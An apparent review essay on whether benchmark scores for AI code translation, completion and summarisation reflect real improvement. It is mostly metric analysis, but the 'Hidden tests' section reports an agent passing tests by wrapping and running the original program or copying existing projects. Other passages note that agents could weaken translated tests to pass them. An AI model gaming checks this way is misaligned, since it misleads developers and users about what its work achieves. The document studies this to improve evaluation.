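Where tests exist, similarity scores can still help check whether translations follow the target language's conventions. Lachaux and colleagues note that traditional rule-based translators often produce code that is hard to read and ignores these conventions. Reporting BLEU separately for the translations that pass would give some idea of whether a training change has made working code more conventional, as distinct from making more of the code work.

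## Translation of whole repositories: what passing tests establishes

Moving real software to a new language means translating a whole repository, the collection of files that makes up a project. A model that has become better at translating single functions will not necessarily do this better, because much of the work is getting the functions to run together as a project. A translated function may call another by the wrong name or with the wrong arguments. A Java project built with Maven needs a configuration file, `pom.xml`, that lists the libraries it uses, and a mistake there can stop the project from running even if every function is correct. Some libraries have no equivalent in the new language. The language may also have its own conventions, such as how to report errors, which the whole project should follow.

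### One function inside a real project

Ou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Repository-level Context Code Translation Benchmark Targeting Rust*, studied a case between translating isolated functions and translating whole repositories. Their benchmark, RustRepoTrans, has 375 tasks from open-source projects in C, Java and Python that developers had already rewritten in Rust. The model translates one function at a time, but the result has to work inside the existing Rust project, so the model also receives the first line of the Rust function and the functions, variables and data types that it depends on. Tests from the Rust project check the result.

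Claude 3.5, the best of the four models tested on RustRepoTrans in 2024, passed the tests on 43.5% of the tasks, compared with 74.3% on earlier benchmarks without repository context. Problems with dependencies, such as failing to find the right function or variable, accounted for 61.9% of the failures on RustRepoTrans. The drop of 30.8 points is not due only to context, because RustRepoTrans takes its functions from working software, while the older sets consist largely of programming exercises and contest problems.

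### Scoring a whole repository

In *RepoTransBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had models translate 100 complete Python repositories into Java, including configuration files and any data files the programs read. They left out projects that rely on libraries such as PyTorch, which would be very hard to rebuild in Java, so the set is easier than much real Python code. A language model translated the original tests, and people ran and corrected the translated versions.

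Each repository counted as a single success or failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest success rate of the 11 models on the first attempt, at 7.33%. After five rounds in which the models received their error messages and tried again, GPT-4o had the highest, at 21%.

All-or-nothing scoring can hide an improvement. If a C# translation calls `getIndex` when the function is named `GetIndex`, the project does not compile and every test fails, however good the rest of the code is. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Skeleton-Guided-Translation*, tried to solve this with TRANSREPO-BENCH, a set of 13 Java repositories to translate into C#. For each repository they prepared a skeleton, a C# version with all the files and function headings but only trivial function bodies, such as `return 0;`. For each test, they copy the translated functions it uses into the skeleton, compile the project and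 run the test. The misspelt call then affects only the tests that use the function containing it.

When GPT-4o's translations were compiled as whole projects, 11 of the 13 scored zero. When each test was scored separately, ten of them passed at least one. The best model, DeepSeek-v3, produced code that compiled for 71.1% of the tests and passed 22.3% (17.6% in another table).

The skeleton also helps the model, which receives it along with the Java code. Without one, GPT-4o passed only 3.3% of the tests, largely because the tests could not find the functions they were supposed to call. Some of that code may have worked but used different function names. Correcting each skeleton took between 25 minutes and four and a half hours, although no repository has more than 1,605 lines.

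### Function-level scores near their ceiling

These models are from 2024, and translating single functions has since become too easy to distinguish between good systems. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 systems on two function-level sets, G-TransEval and TransCoder-Uni. They also tested the systems that could handle longer code on ClassEval-T, which involves translating a whole class (a unit that combines data with the functions that use it). The table shows computational accuracy for three of the systems.

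| System | G-TransEval | TransCoder-Uni | ClassEval-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 93.2% | 90.1% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 92.9% | 89.8% | 22.9% |
| UniTrans, built on GPT-3.5-turbo | 94.4% | 91.7% | 24.8% |

GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, scores slightly higher than the much newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash on both function-level sets but four points lower on classes. UniTrans, which generates tests and uses them to repair translations, adds 1.1 points to its base model on G-TransEval and 6.0 on ClassEval-T. A gain that looks negligible when scores are near the ceiling can therefore be larger on harder problems. These differences are still modest evidence, because ClassEval-T has only 94 problems, each translated in six directions.

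The code is less broken than the low scores on classes suggest. UniTrans's translations compiled in 89.4% of cases, and more than half of the 150 failures that Fan and colleagues inspected came from function headings that did not match those the tests required. In one function translated from JavaScript to C#, the model returned an `int[]`, a plain array of whole numbers, but the tests required a `List<int>`. JavaScript does not declare types, so the source code did not specify which to use. A programmer porting the whole program could have chosen either, as long as the rest of the code agreed. A translation's score therefore depends partly on its resemblance to the reference, even though running the code was meant to avoid this.

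In *Bridging Functional Correctness and Runtime Efficiency Gaps in LLM-Based Code Translation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one system, SwiftTrans, at every scale. It uses small models trained to write ten varied translations and choose the best for correctness and speed. They compared it with F2STrans, an earlier small model fine-tuned for translation, and with the much larger Qwen3-Next-80B, which they prompted but did not fine-tune. The benchmarks included two at repository level, AlphaTrans and RepoTrans.

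| System | Single programs, average of three sets | ClassEval-T | AlphaTrans | RepoTrans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 73.3% | 18.6% | 23.1% | 3.0% |
| F2STrans | 84.6% | 21.6% | 16.6% | 0.0% |
| SwiftTrans | 90.2% | 28.4% | 27.5% | 7.3% |

F2STrans leads Qwen3-Next-80B by 11.3 points on single programs but trails it on both repository-level sets. Code in AlphaTrans averages over 5,000 tokens, which probably puts a small model at a disadvantage. SwiftTrans, however, leads F2STrans on all four measures. A gain on short programs is therefore not enough to predict a gain on repositories.

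### Tests that accept wrong translations

All of these scores depend on the quality of the tests, and a project's own tests often check too little. Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues (2025), in *MatchFixAgent*, measured the problem by rechecking translations that existing tools had already judged, mostly by running such tests. In their system, a language model compares a function with its translation in six respects, including control flow, library calls and error handling. An agent then writes new tests in both languages and runs them, and another agent decides whether the two versions are equivalent.

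They applied the system to 2,219 pairs of functions from 24 projects. Among the pairs with a verdict from both methods, the verdicts matched in 72.8%. Two of the researchers examined 145 of the disagreements by hand and decided that the earlier verdict was wrong in 88. In 42 of those cases, the cause was inadequate unit tests.

For example, one Go function counts the characters in a text, but its Rust translation used `.len()`, which counts bytes. The two counts are the same for unaccented English letters, and the project's tests contained nothing else, so the translation passed. When MatchFixAgent tested it with an emoji, which is one character but four bytes, the results differed.

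The sample consists of disputed cases, so these figures cannot be used to estimate how many passing translations are wrong overall. When the two methods agreed, they were right on 106 of the 110 pairs the researchers checked. But many functions had no usable check. In a Java library for file uploads, the tests covered only a fifth of the functions. The existing tool could not assess 172 of 192, so a pass rate calculated from the remaining 20 would be weak evidence about the library as a whole.

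Unit tests must also be translated before they can run in the new language, and some systems leave that job to the agents that translate the code. *ReCodeAgent* (2026) describes a system of four agents that translates 118 projects together with their tests and aims to make all the translated tests pass. If the agents weaken a test while translating it, their code is more likely to pass it.

Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, measured how much tests lose in this way. Three agents, running on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, translated only the tests from 50 C++ projects that already had complete Rust versions. The researchers then planted small bugs in the code, such as a reversed comparison, and counted how many the tests caught.

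The original C++ tests caught 55.9% of the planted bugs on average, and the translated tests caught between 48.9% and 51.4%. Results varied widely between projects. In 55% of them, the translated tests caught fewer bugs than the originals, and in the worst case almost 70% fewer. The comparison is approximate because the planted bugs cannot be exactly the same in two languages. Even so, when an agent writes both the code and the tests, a training change could raise its pass rate just by making its tests less demanding.

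### Hidden tests and standard interfaces

An agent that can read the tests can fit its code to them, for example by handling only the inputs they contain. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with hidden tests that don't need to be translated. It contains 21 open-source projects that people run from the command line or that other programs use through web requests. Each test sends a command or request and compares the response with the expected one, so the same test works whatever language the program is written in.

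The projects cover eight languages. Li and colleagues derived 11,616 tests from the projects' own, removing tests of internal details and confirming that the original programs passed the rest. The agent receives the original code, an empty folder and the commands for building and running the result. The tests stay outside its workspace until it has finished.

| Size of the original project | Projects | Average share of tests passed |
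|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 3 | 91.3% |
| 10,000 to 50,000 lines | 7 | 66.9% |
| Over 50,000 lines | 11 | 15.3% |

The averages cover four combinations of agent software and model, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do much better on large projects. Part of the decline came from agents stopping too soon. They had four hours for each project but used between 16 and 39 minutes on average. OpenAI's agent Codex stopped after writing 1,059 lines for Hugo, a website generator with 122,000 lines.

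A single bug can also determine a whole repository's score. OpenCode, an open-source agent, averaged 42.0% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 43.0% with GPT-5.2. On one project, a tool for managing code changes, it scored 0.5% with Claude and 99.5% with GPT-5.2, because the Claude version had a syntax error that prevented the program from starting. Without that project, Claude would lead by 44.0% to 40.2%. A training change that prevented one such error could raise the average by almost five points, so a gain of that size on 21 projects is weak evidence that the model translates better.

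Hiding the tests did not stop every shortcut. In an early trial with ten projects, Codex passed 99.5% of the tests, but for five projects it had written a small program that simply ran the original. For two more it relied on outside libraries or copied existing projects. Claude Code attempted a real translation of nine projects and scored lower. Tests of behaviour cannot detect a program that runs the original, because it behaves as the original does. Li and colleagues then explicitly banned these shortcuts in the instructions, warned that violations would score zero, and report that this ended them. Anyone who repeats the test with a new model would need to check for shortcuts again, especially if its developers had trained it to pass tests.

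### Differential testing, fuzzing and proof

Supporters of testing can reply that these faults call for better checks. In differential testing, the original program can supply the expected result for any input, and fuzzing can generate many inputs automatically. The emoji test shows how much one well-chosen input can add, and the C-to-Rust re-testing described earlier also caught faults that other checks had missed.

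Generated inputs work less well deep inside a large project. Ibrahimzada and colleagues note that fuzzing has difficulty building the complex objects that real functions take, and often produces invalid inputs that make a correct translation look wrong. Their own system, MatchFixAgent, made the same kind of mistake when it rejected the Rust version of a function from a text-ranking library. The two versions differed when a table started out with a particular entry, but the library never creates such a table in normal use. On RustRepoTrans, where people had written the translations, MatchFixAgent was right in only 12.5% of the disputes.

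A proof of equivalence would cover every input, including untested ones, but someone would still have to define which inputs can occur and which differences matter. In one RustRepoTrans pair, the C function checks for a missing value and returns a copy of a stored setting. The Rust function needs no check, because Rust's type system rules out the missing value, and it returns a read-only reference instead of a copy. MatchFixAgent classified the two as different, but the researchers judged that a developer would not care. They also set aside 11 disputes in which the Rust function was right for its project but did not do exactly what the original did. Strict equivalence could not be proved for these functions, even though developers had ported them properly.

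### Speed, safety and style

A translation can pass every test and still be slow. SwiftTrans translated 90.2% of the single programs correctly, compared with 86.4% for GPT-5. Its translations also ran faster, averaging 292 milliseconds against 528 for GPT-5's. Part of the difference in running time reflects correctness, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues assigned a fixed slow time to every failed translation. But both systems had so few failures that most of the difference must come from faster code, which a pass rate doesn't measure.

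They trace the slowness to the habit of copying the structure of the source program. This avoids errors, but it preserves any inefficient code and neglects the new language's built-in functions. Copying should also help on benchmarks like CodeTrans, whose references stay close to the original. Asking for speed in the prompt reduced GPT-5's average time to 453 milliseconds, but it also lowered accuracy to 79.8%.

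Safety is a common reason for moving to Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of code that could misuse memory. Programmers can bypass some of these checks by marking code as `unsafe`. A C program translated mostly into unsafe Rust could pass the same tests as a safe version but provide much less of this protection.

Tests of behaviour reveal even less about style. RepoMod-Bench lets agents organise the new code however they like, so a translation in one enormous file can score as well as one that a team could maintain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through code. SwiftTrans averages 5.7 and F2STrans 7.0, so SwiftTrans writes simpler code by this measure, but Python or Go programmers may still find it unnatural. To find out, researchers would have to ask them, or compare the code with a good human port where one exists.

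## Completion: whether matching the developer's next line measures usefulness

Most completion benchmarks hide part of a developer's file and reward output that resembles the hidden code. But programmers want suggestions that save them work. A useful suggestion could be the line they were about to type, a different line that does the same job, or a faulty one that is quick to fix.

### The line tests in CodeXGLUE

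For the Python test, Lu and colleagues took 10,000 files from the test portion of PY150 and picked a random line from each to complete. The model is given only the code before that point, which must make up at least 15% of the file. In their example, the code stops after `for ind, (F_s_ind, feature) in`, and the developer continued with `enumerate(zip(F_s, bebf_features)):`. The missing code is usually short, averaging 6.56 tokens in Python and 10.49 in Java.

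Lu and colleagues also removed all comments and emptied every string of more than 15 characters. The model therefore never has to predict the wording of an error message, but it also lacks comments that might have explained what comes next. It doesn't receive the code after the gap either, which a programmer working in the middle of a file would have on the screen.

Their Python results show how edit similarity behaves on such short pieces of code. The last column can be calculated from the other two, because every exact match has an edit similarity of 100.

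| Model | Exact match | Edit similarity | Average similarity of the other lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 17.93 | 50.05 | 39.1 |
| Transformer | 36.65 | 67.51 | 48.7 |
| GPT-2 | 38.55 | 68.94 | 49.5 |
| CodeGPT-adapted | 39.65 | 69.84 | 50.0 |

The LSTM, an older kind of neural network, scored half the maximum for similarity, although more than 80% of its lines differed from the developer's. Lines of code share brackets, keywords and the names of nearby variables, so a line that calls the wrong function can easily score 39.

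The last two rows show the effect of a training change. CodeGPT-adapted is GPT-2 with further pre-training on code, and both models then received the same fine-tuning. The extra pre-training produced 110 more exact matches in 10,000 lines and raised edit similarity by 0.90 points. If GPT-2's predictions for those 110 lines were about as close as its other misses, those lines account for roughly 0.56 of the 0.90 points. The rest came from predictions that still did not match but were closer to the developer's text, which may or may not have made them more useful.

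### Context from other files

*RepoCoder* (2023) introduced RepoEval, a benchmark built from Python projects. The model fills in single lines, function calls (mainly to functions the project defines) or whole function bodies, and can use code from the rest of the project. The projects' unit tests check the function bodies, while lines and calls are usually scored by exact match and edit similarity. *RepoBench* (2023) sets a similar next-line task in Python and Java. CrossCodeEval covers four languages and focuses on lines that depend on other files.

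A large project does not fit into a model's input, so a search program called a retriever usually finds relevant pieces of other files and puts them before the unfinished code. Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?*, measured the effect of retrieval on models with 6 to 9 billion parameters. Without it, the models matched 43.8% of RepoEval's lines but only 9.1% of CrossCodeEval's. Retrieval with the best of four ways of cutting files into pieces raised these figures to 56.9% and 28.4%.

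The choice of pieces also had a large effect. The models matched 51.3% of RepoEval's lines when each piece was a function, 5.6 points fewer than when the pieces were overlapping blocks of fixed size. This difference is five times the gain in exact match from CodeGPT's extra pre-training on code, and it involved no change to the model.

Better retrieval can therefore look like better completion. In *AlignCoder*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an 18.1% improvement in exact match on the Python part of CrossCodeEval. They achieved this by sampling draft completions to guide the search and training the retriever to use them. Such a gain would benefit users, but it does not show that the model writing the code has improved.

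### Where the gap starts and ends

Choosing lines at random can produce strange tests. *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* found six cases in RepoEval where the whole answer is an opening brace. Its own benchmark, StmtEval, hides complete statements, which can span several lines. A second version cuts each statement at a random character, so the model sees the beginning. Each version comes with and without the code that follows the gap.

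The table shows exact-match scores for two models with about 7 billion parameters and one with 121 million, which is small enough to run on a programmer's own computer.

| What the model sees | Small model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier code only | 28.3 | 43.8 | 47.7 |
| Earlier code and the start of the statement | 60.8 | 69.3 | 69.9 |
| Earlier and later code | 53.0 | 62.7 | 65.8 |
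| Earlier and later code and the start of the statement | 72.1 | 80.3 | 79.1 |

Qwen2.5-Coder scores from 47.7 to 79.1 on the same 999 statements. The models' scores are also closer together on the easier versions. The small model trails Qwen by 19.4 points when given only earlier code and by 7.0 when given everything. DeepSeek-Coder moves ahead of Qwen in the last row, although its lead of 12 statements could be chance. The CodeXGLUE tests also provide only earlier code, so they probably exaggerate the difference between models that a programmer would notice when editing an existing file.

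A model may also fill the gap correctly and then keep writing, repeating code that is already there. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Delulu*, found this in a gap-filling benchmark of 1,951 samples in seven languages. Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 billion parameters matched the reference in 44.0% of cases, compared with 40.2% for the 7-billion version. The larger model kept writing in places where the smaller one stopped, and the researchers could not explain why.

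Editors and benchmarks can both hide this fault by cutting a suggestion at the end of the line. Erfanian and colleagues cut the output of the CodeLlama and StarCoder2 models to the number of lines in the reference, which is unknown when the code has yet to be written. They did the same for the smallest Qwen model but relied on the larger ones to stop on their own, which may have given CodeLlama an advantage.

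### Running the completed code

Few benchmarks check single-line completions by running the code, because each project must be set up and, as *M2rc-Eval* (2024) points out, every gap needs a test that depends on the missing code. Where such tests exist, the check is simple. In *Repoformer* (2024), a completion passes if replacing the original code with it does not make any unit test fail.

Three benchmarks score the same models both by exact match and by running the code, and the two rankings differ in all three. In *Delulu*, CodeLlama with 13 billion parameters had the second-highest exact match of 11 models, 47.3%, but came fifth when the code was run, passing in 71.9% of cases. Qwen2.5-Coder with 14 billion parameters had a slightly lower exact match, 46.2%, but passed in 81.5% of cases. The benchmark targets invented names, such as a method that a library does not have, and excludes errors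 of logic, so passing it shows less than passing a project's full tests would.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ExecRepoBench*, used such tests. They removed about 1,200 pieces of code from 50 Python projects, ranging from part of an expression to a function body, and ran each project's tests on the completed code. These are some of their results:

| Model | Edit similarity | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
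| Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-C, 7B | 72.1 | 44.2 |
| StarCoder, 7B | 30.3 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 33B | 45.7 | 32.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B | 43.3 | 29.5 |
| Granite-Coder, 8B | 1.9 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 8.3 | 19.8 |

StarCoder passed slightly more often than the larger DeepSeek-Coder, although its edit similarity was 15 points lower. Granite-Coder passed almost as often as the smaller DeepSeek-Coder with hardly any similarity. Yang and colleagues take Granite-Coder's result as evidence against edit similarity, but it may have more to do with the tests. On single lines, Granite-Coder had a similarity of 0.0 and still passed 20 of 34 cases. Correct Python would almost always share some characters with the original line, so it is more likely that the model often returned nothing usable and the projects' tests did not detect the missing line. If so, every model's pass rate includes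 cases that would pass without a usable completion.

The top and bottom rows show the same model before and after fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues trained it on nearly 3 million examples, including some with gaps cut the same way as the benchmark's. Edit similarity rose by 63.8 points and pass@1 by 24.4. The starting score of 8.3 is suspiciously low, because the same base model reached 85.0 on RepoEval's lines in the study that introduced StmtEval. The tasks differ, but a gap that wide suggests a problem with the prompt or with where the model stopped generating. Much of the gain may therefore have come from learning the expected form of answer, which is useful in an editor but a smaller achievement than learning to write better code.

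*DevBench* adds an LLM judge to the comparison and tests more recent models. Its 1,800 tasks are based on a study of over a billion completions in real editors, which identified where programmers needed help. Three older language models wrote the tasks, and the missing code in each is about 12 lines long. The first-line figures below are averages over six programming languages.

| Model | pass@1 | First line identical to reference | Judge's score, out of 10 |
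|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | 45.6% | 6.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% | 53.3% | 7.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5% | 41.1% | 6.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.8% | 42.6% | 9.13 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 32.1% | 36.3% | 9.22 |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro pass the tests at about the same rate, but DeepSeek matches the first line of the reference much more often. On the tasks about complex syntax, DeepSeek matched the first line slightly more often than GPT-5.5 (54.3% against 53.3%) but passed far less often (32.4% against 51.4%). Language models, not developers, wrote the references, and an earlier DeepSeek model wrote a third of them. The designers found no sign that models passed more often on tasks from their own family, but that check did not cover whether their completions were also more similar to the references.

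The judge scored Llama and Mistral highest, but they passed the tests less often than the other three models. The judge rated relevance and helpfulness, so some disagreement with the tests is natural, but one result looks like an error. Mistral's C# completions had no matching first lines and a similarity of zero. If they had been worthless, Mistral's average score from the judge could not have exceeded 8.33, yet it was 9.22. Either the similarity calculation failed or the judge gave high scores to unusable code.

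### What programmers find useful

In 2019, Hellendoorn and colleagues published *When Code Completion Fails*, a case study of real-world completions. *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (Dibia, Fourney and colleagues, 2022) cites it among research questioning whether popular metrics capture what people need.

Dibia and colleagues showed 49 professional programmers solutions to HumanEval problems by models of the time, next to the reference solution, and asked them to rate how useful the model's code would be as a starting point. After excluding three participants, they had ratings for 290 solutions. Of the 77 that passed their tests, 75 were rated at least "somewhat useful", and 90 of the 213 that failed (42%) were too. One of these 90, for a problem about counting even and odd numbers, only needed an absolute value to work.

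| Score | Correlation with usefulness |
|---|---|
| Passing the tests | 0.62 |
| Edit similarity | 0.48 |
| BLEU | 0.36 |
| Passing the tests plus edit similarity, capped at 1 | 0.70 |

The combined score gives full marks to code that works and partial credit to failed code that resembles the reference. Its higher correlation supports the argument that some failures are better than others. But the study also weakens the usual argument for edit similarity, which is that it measures the effort of correcting the code. Edit similarity had a correlation of only 0.48 with the effort programmers expected, compared with 0.62 for passing the tests.

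The 42% does not describe ordinary use. Dibia and colleagues chose many problems on which tests and similarity gave conflicting results, including some where a failed solution looked like the reference. They also asked how much work it would take to turn the code into something similar to the reference, which may have favoured solutions that resembled it. They used whole functions, and a nearly correct function can save several minutes, while correcting a wrong six-token line may take as long as typing it.

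Programmers' choices between two suggestions would be more direct evidence of usefulness, but they are hard to predict automatically. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), the best LLM judge picked the preferred completion in only 60.8% of cases. Scores on general tests of LLM judges poorly predicted which judge would do well.

Usefulness also depends on speed. In a survey cited by the StmtEval study, 44% of developers expected a completed statement within half a second. Given the code before and after the gap, Qwen2.5-Coder took 592 milliseconds, including an assumed network delay of 200, and the small local model took 295. A programmer might prefer the small model's suggestions even though fewer of them match the reference. The study combines the two models by calling the large one when the small one has low confidence or the user rejects its suggestion. Its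 simulated users accept a suggestion only when it is identical to the reference. Real users would also accept some that differ, including a few they would later regret.

### Predicting the next edit

Some newer tools also suggest where to make the next change. If a programmer adds a parameter to a function, the tool might jump to a call that now needs another argument. *Next Edit Prediction* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 210 commits, which are saved sets of changes to a project. The model is given every change in a commit except the last, which it has to predict.

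Often several next edits would be right. If three calls need the new argument, for example, a programmer could start with any of them. A commit also does not record the order in which the developer worked, because it lists changes by their position in the file. The benchmark therefore has four scores. Exact match requires the recorded edit and nothing else, while partial match allows additional edits. Position match checks only the location, and an LLM judge assesses the result as a whole.

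| Model | Exact match | Partial match | Position match | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32B, fine-tuned | 51.4 | 52.4 | 73.8 | 61.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 46.7 | 68.6 | 80.0 | 65.2 |

Qwen leads on exact match but trails on every other measure. Claude's output contained the recorded edit much more often, but in over a fifth of the commits it also contained other edits. Qwen had learned from 3,211 training examples that the answer is always a single edit, while Claude had one example in its prompt. A researcher relying on exact match would therefore conclude that fine-tuning had improved Qwen's predictions, when much of its lead comes from knowing the format. Whether the extra edits are a fault depends on the commit, since they could be the other two calls that needed changing or changes nobody wanted. The judge rejected at least seven of Claude's outputs that contained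 the recorded edit, so it did not always accept the extra edits.

### When the developer's line is the best answer

Matching is a more plausible measure of usefulness when the missing code is short and the surrounding project largely determines it. After `for ind, (F_s_ind, feature) in`, a programmer needs an expression that yields a number and a pair of values, and `enumerate(zip(...))` is the usual way to write it. A suggestion identical to what the programmer had in mind also takes almost no time to check. If the suggestion is an equivalent line in another style, the programmer has to read and understand it, which can cancel out the time saved on typing.

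Lines also repeat within a project. When the StmtEval team ran their small model on 41,000 validation samples, 14.4% of its completions already appeared in the code above the gap. Where lines repeat, the developer's line is a reasonable target, and a model that often misses it is probably failing to use the context.

Exact match still rejects a lot of good code. In *Delulu*, the largest Qwen model reproduced the reference in 54.1% of cases, but 84.5% of its completions passed. This distorts a comparison of two models less if exact match rejects a similar share of good answers from each. The shares may differ if one model has learned when to stop or has trained on the same developers' code.

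CrossCodeEval offers some protection against that kind of imitation, because a model that has not seen the project before cannot work out the name of a function in another file from general coding habits. Retrieval raised exact match on this benchmark from 9.1% to 28.4%, most likely because the models found names they could not otherwise have known, and a programmer would notice the difference.

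## Summarisation: how large a gain must be before readers notice

Summaries can't be tested by running them, so claims of improvement usually rest on a score for similarity to a reference summary. CodeXGLUE uses BLEU, and a new model typically scores less than two points above the previous one. Researchers have since collected thousands of human ratings of summaries, which give some idea of whether readers notice a gain of that size.

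### Where the references come from

CodeXGLUE takes its summarisation test from CodeSearchNet, where the reference summary is the first paragraph of a function's documentation. Mastropaolo and colleagues explain that for Java this means the text up to the first full stop. Lu and colleagues then removed functions that a parser could not read, as well as comments that were not in English, contained special markup, or were shorter than three tokens or longer than 256.

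These filters remove obviously unsuitable text, but they do not separate good summaries from bad ones. Suppose a developer documents the `area` function with "Used by the layout code. Multiplies width by height." The reference becomes "Used by the layout code", and a model that describes the calculation gets almost no credit. Comments also become outdated, because developers often change a function without updating its comment.

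Mastropaolo and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen Java references and classed 95 as genuine summaries. This is reassuring about the extraction, but they checked only whether the text summarised the method's purpose, so a vague or incomplete comment could still count as a summary.

Professional programmers were more critical. In *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization*, Haque, Eberhart and colleagues had 30 of them rate summaries of 210 Java methods from another open-source collection, on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The original developers had written some of the summaries and a simple neural network had generated the others. On average, the programmers rated the network's summaries as more accurate (2.64 against 3.05) but the developers' as more complete (2.47 against 2.85).

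For one method, `buildSpatialQueryString`, the network wrote "build a query from the given string", which does little more than repeat the name. The developer's comment added that the query was spatial and used the syntax of a particular plugin. Raters scored the network's summary higher for accuracy and the developer's higher for completeness. A model that just rephrases function names can therefore produce summaries that are fairly accurate but tell the reader little.

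A summary that perfectly matches a poor reference does not help the reader. Mastropaolo and colleagues describe a generated summary that received full marks on the similarity metrics because it was identical to the developer's comment, but the people who rated it thought it was poor.

### The two-point threshold

*Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks* (Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova, 2021) is the main study of how large a gain must be before readers notice. Five models each summarised the same 383 Java methods. The study compared the models using the overall scores, from 0 to 100, that 226 raters gave the summaries.

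Five models make only ten pairs, too few to show how the size of a lead matters. Roy and colleagues therefore added 100 artificial models, made by swapping summaries between the real ones. With the original five, these make up to 5,460 pairs. Evtikhiev and colleagues later applied the same method to generated code.

For each pair, they checked whether a significant lead on a metric came with a significant difference in the human scores. A lead without such a difference is a false alarm.

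When the lead was less than two points, none of the metrics was a reliable guide to the human scores. Leads below 1.5 points were not even statistically significant on the metrics themselves. With leads of between two and five points, METEOR and chrF became highly reliable, but corpus BLEU, which pools its counts over the whole test set, did not. BLEU had the highest rate of false alarms whatever the size of the lead.

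The two better metrics, METEOR and chrF, depend less on exact wording. METEOR matches identical words first, then words with the same stem, then synonyms, and it gives more weight to covering the reference than to avoiding extra words. chrF compares runs of one to six characters. Both give credit for "computes" where the reference has "compute", while BLEU treats these as unrelated words. A model that has only learned the developers' preferred verb form therefore gains less on METEOR and chrF than on BLEU.

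By this threshold, a gain of one point is too little evidence on its own that people would prefer the new model's summaries, though some gains of that size may be real. Part of the uncertainty comes from the raters, whose poor agreement with one another makes small real differences harder to detect. More consistent raters might have confirmed some of the smaller leads.

### Published gains

*Multilingual training for Software Engineering* (Ahmed and Devanbu, 2022) lists the published CodeXGLUE scores alongside those of its own two "Polyglot" models. Each score is an average over six programming languages.

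| Model | BLEU | Lead over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 14.32 | |
| Transformer | 15.56 | 1.24 |
| RoBERTa | 16.57 | 1.01 |
| CodeBERT | 17.83 | 1.26 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 18.08 | 0.25 |
| PLBART | 18.32 | 0.24 |
| ProphetNet-X | 18.54 | 0.22 |
| PolyglotCodeBERT | 19.06 | 0.52 |
| PolyglotGraphCodeBERT | 19.10 | 0.04 |

No model in the list scores two points more than the one before it. Even CodeT5, at 19.77, is only 1.94 points above CodeBERT, with several models between them. The 5.45-point gap between Seq2Seq and CodeT5 is much better evidence that readers would prefer CodeT5's summaries than the gap between any two neighbours is for a similar preference.

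### Whether small gains add up

Ahmed and Devanbu knew of the two-point threshold and defended their smaller gain. Researchers normally fine-tune CodeBERT separately for each programming language, which leaves Ruby with about 25,000 training examples, a tenth of Python's. Ahmed and Devanbu pooled the training data for all six languages, reasoning that programmers tend to choose similar names for the same job in any language. BLEU rose by 2.22 points for Ruby, 1.94 for JavaScript and 1.39 for Java, but by less than a point for PHP, Go and Python. The average gain was 1.23 points, or 0.89 when weighted by each language's number of test functions.

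They reply that machine translation between human languages became good through decades of small steps. A change that works with many models and combines with other changes is worth having, even if nobody would notice it by itself. They also compared the two models' scores function by function, instead of relying on corpus-level scores, and found a statistically significant gain in all six languages.

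The gain is probably not a fluke of the test examples, but statistical significance is a poor guide to its size. Ahmed and Devanbu report an overall effect size (Cliff's delta) of 0.016. This means that if we picked a random summary from each model, the chance that the new model's summary had the higher BLEU score would be only 1.6 percentage points greater than the chance that it had the lower score. Someone reading the summaries would not notice a difference that small.

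The argument about small steps is sound if each step improves the content of the summaries. If the steps are partly imitation, they add up to a model that is very good at sounding like the developers in CodeSearchNet. One of Ahmed and Devanbu's examples shows how better content and closer imitation get mixed together. The reference is "set the values from an Array". CodeBERT wrote "Sets the values of the array", which has the wrong meaning, and the model trained on all six languages wrote "Set the values from an Array". The table adds two more possible outputs, scored with the same formula. All four outputs end in a full stop, which counts as a token.

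| Output | Correct meaning | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the values of the array. | No | 25 |
| Set the values of the array. | No | 36 |
| Sets the values from an Array. | Yes | 67 |
| Set the values from an Array. | Yes | 84 |

BLEU does reward correcting the meaning, which adds 42 or 48 points. But changing "Sets" to "Set" adds 11 or 17 points and gives the reader no new information. CodeXGLUE averages the scores of individual summaries, so a training change whose only effect was to make this switch in one summary out of ten could raise the overall score by more than a point.

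Other metrics can help show whether a BLEU gain reflects more than matching verb endings. METEOR gives credit for matching word stems, so verb endings cannot explain much of its 5.6% average rise with pooled training. For PHP, however, METEOR fell slightly while BLEU rose by 0.75 points, so the improvement there is doubtful.

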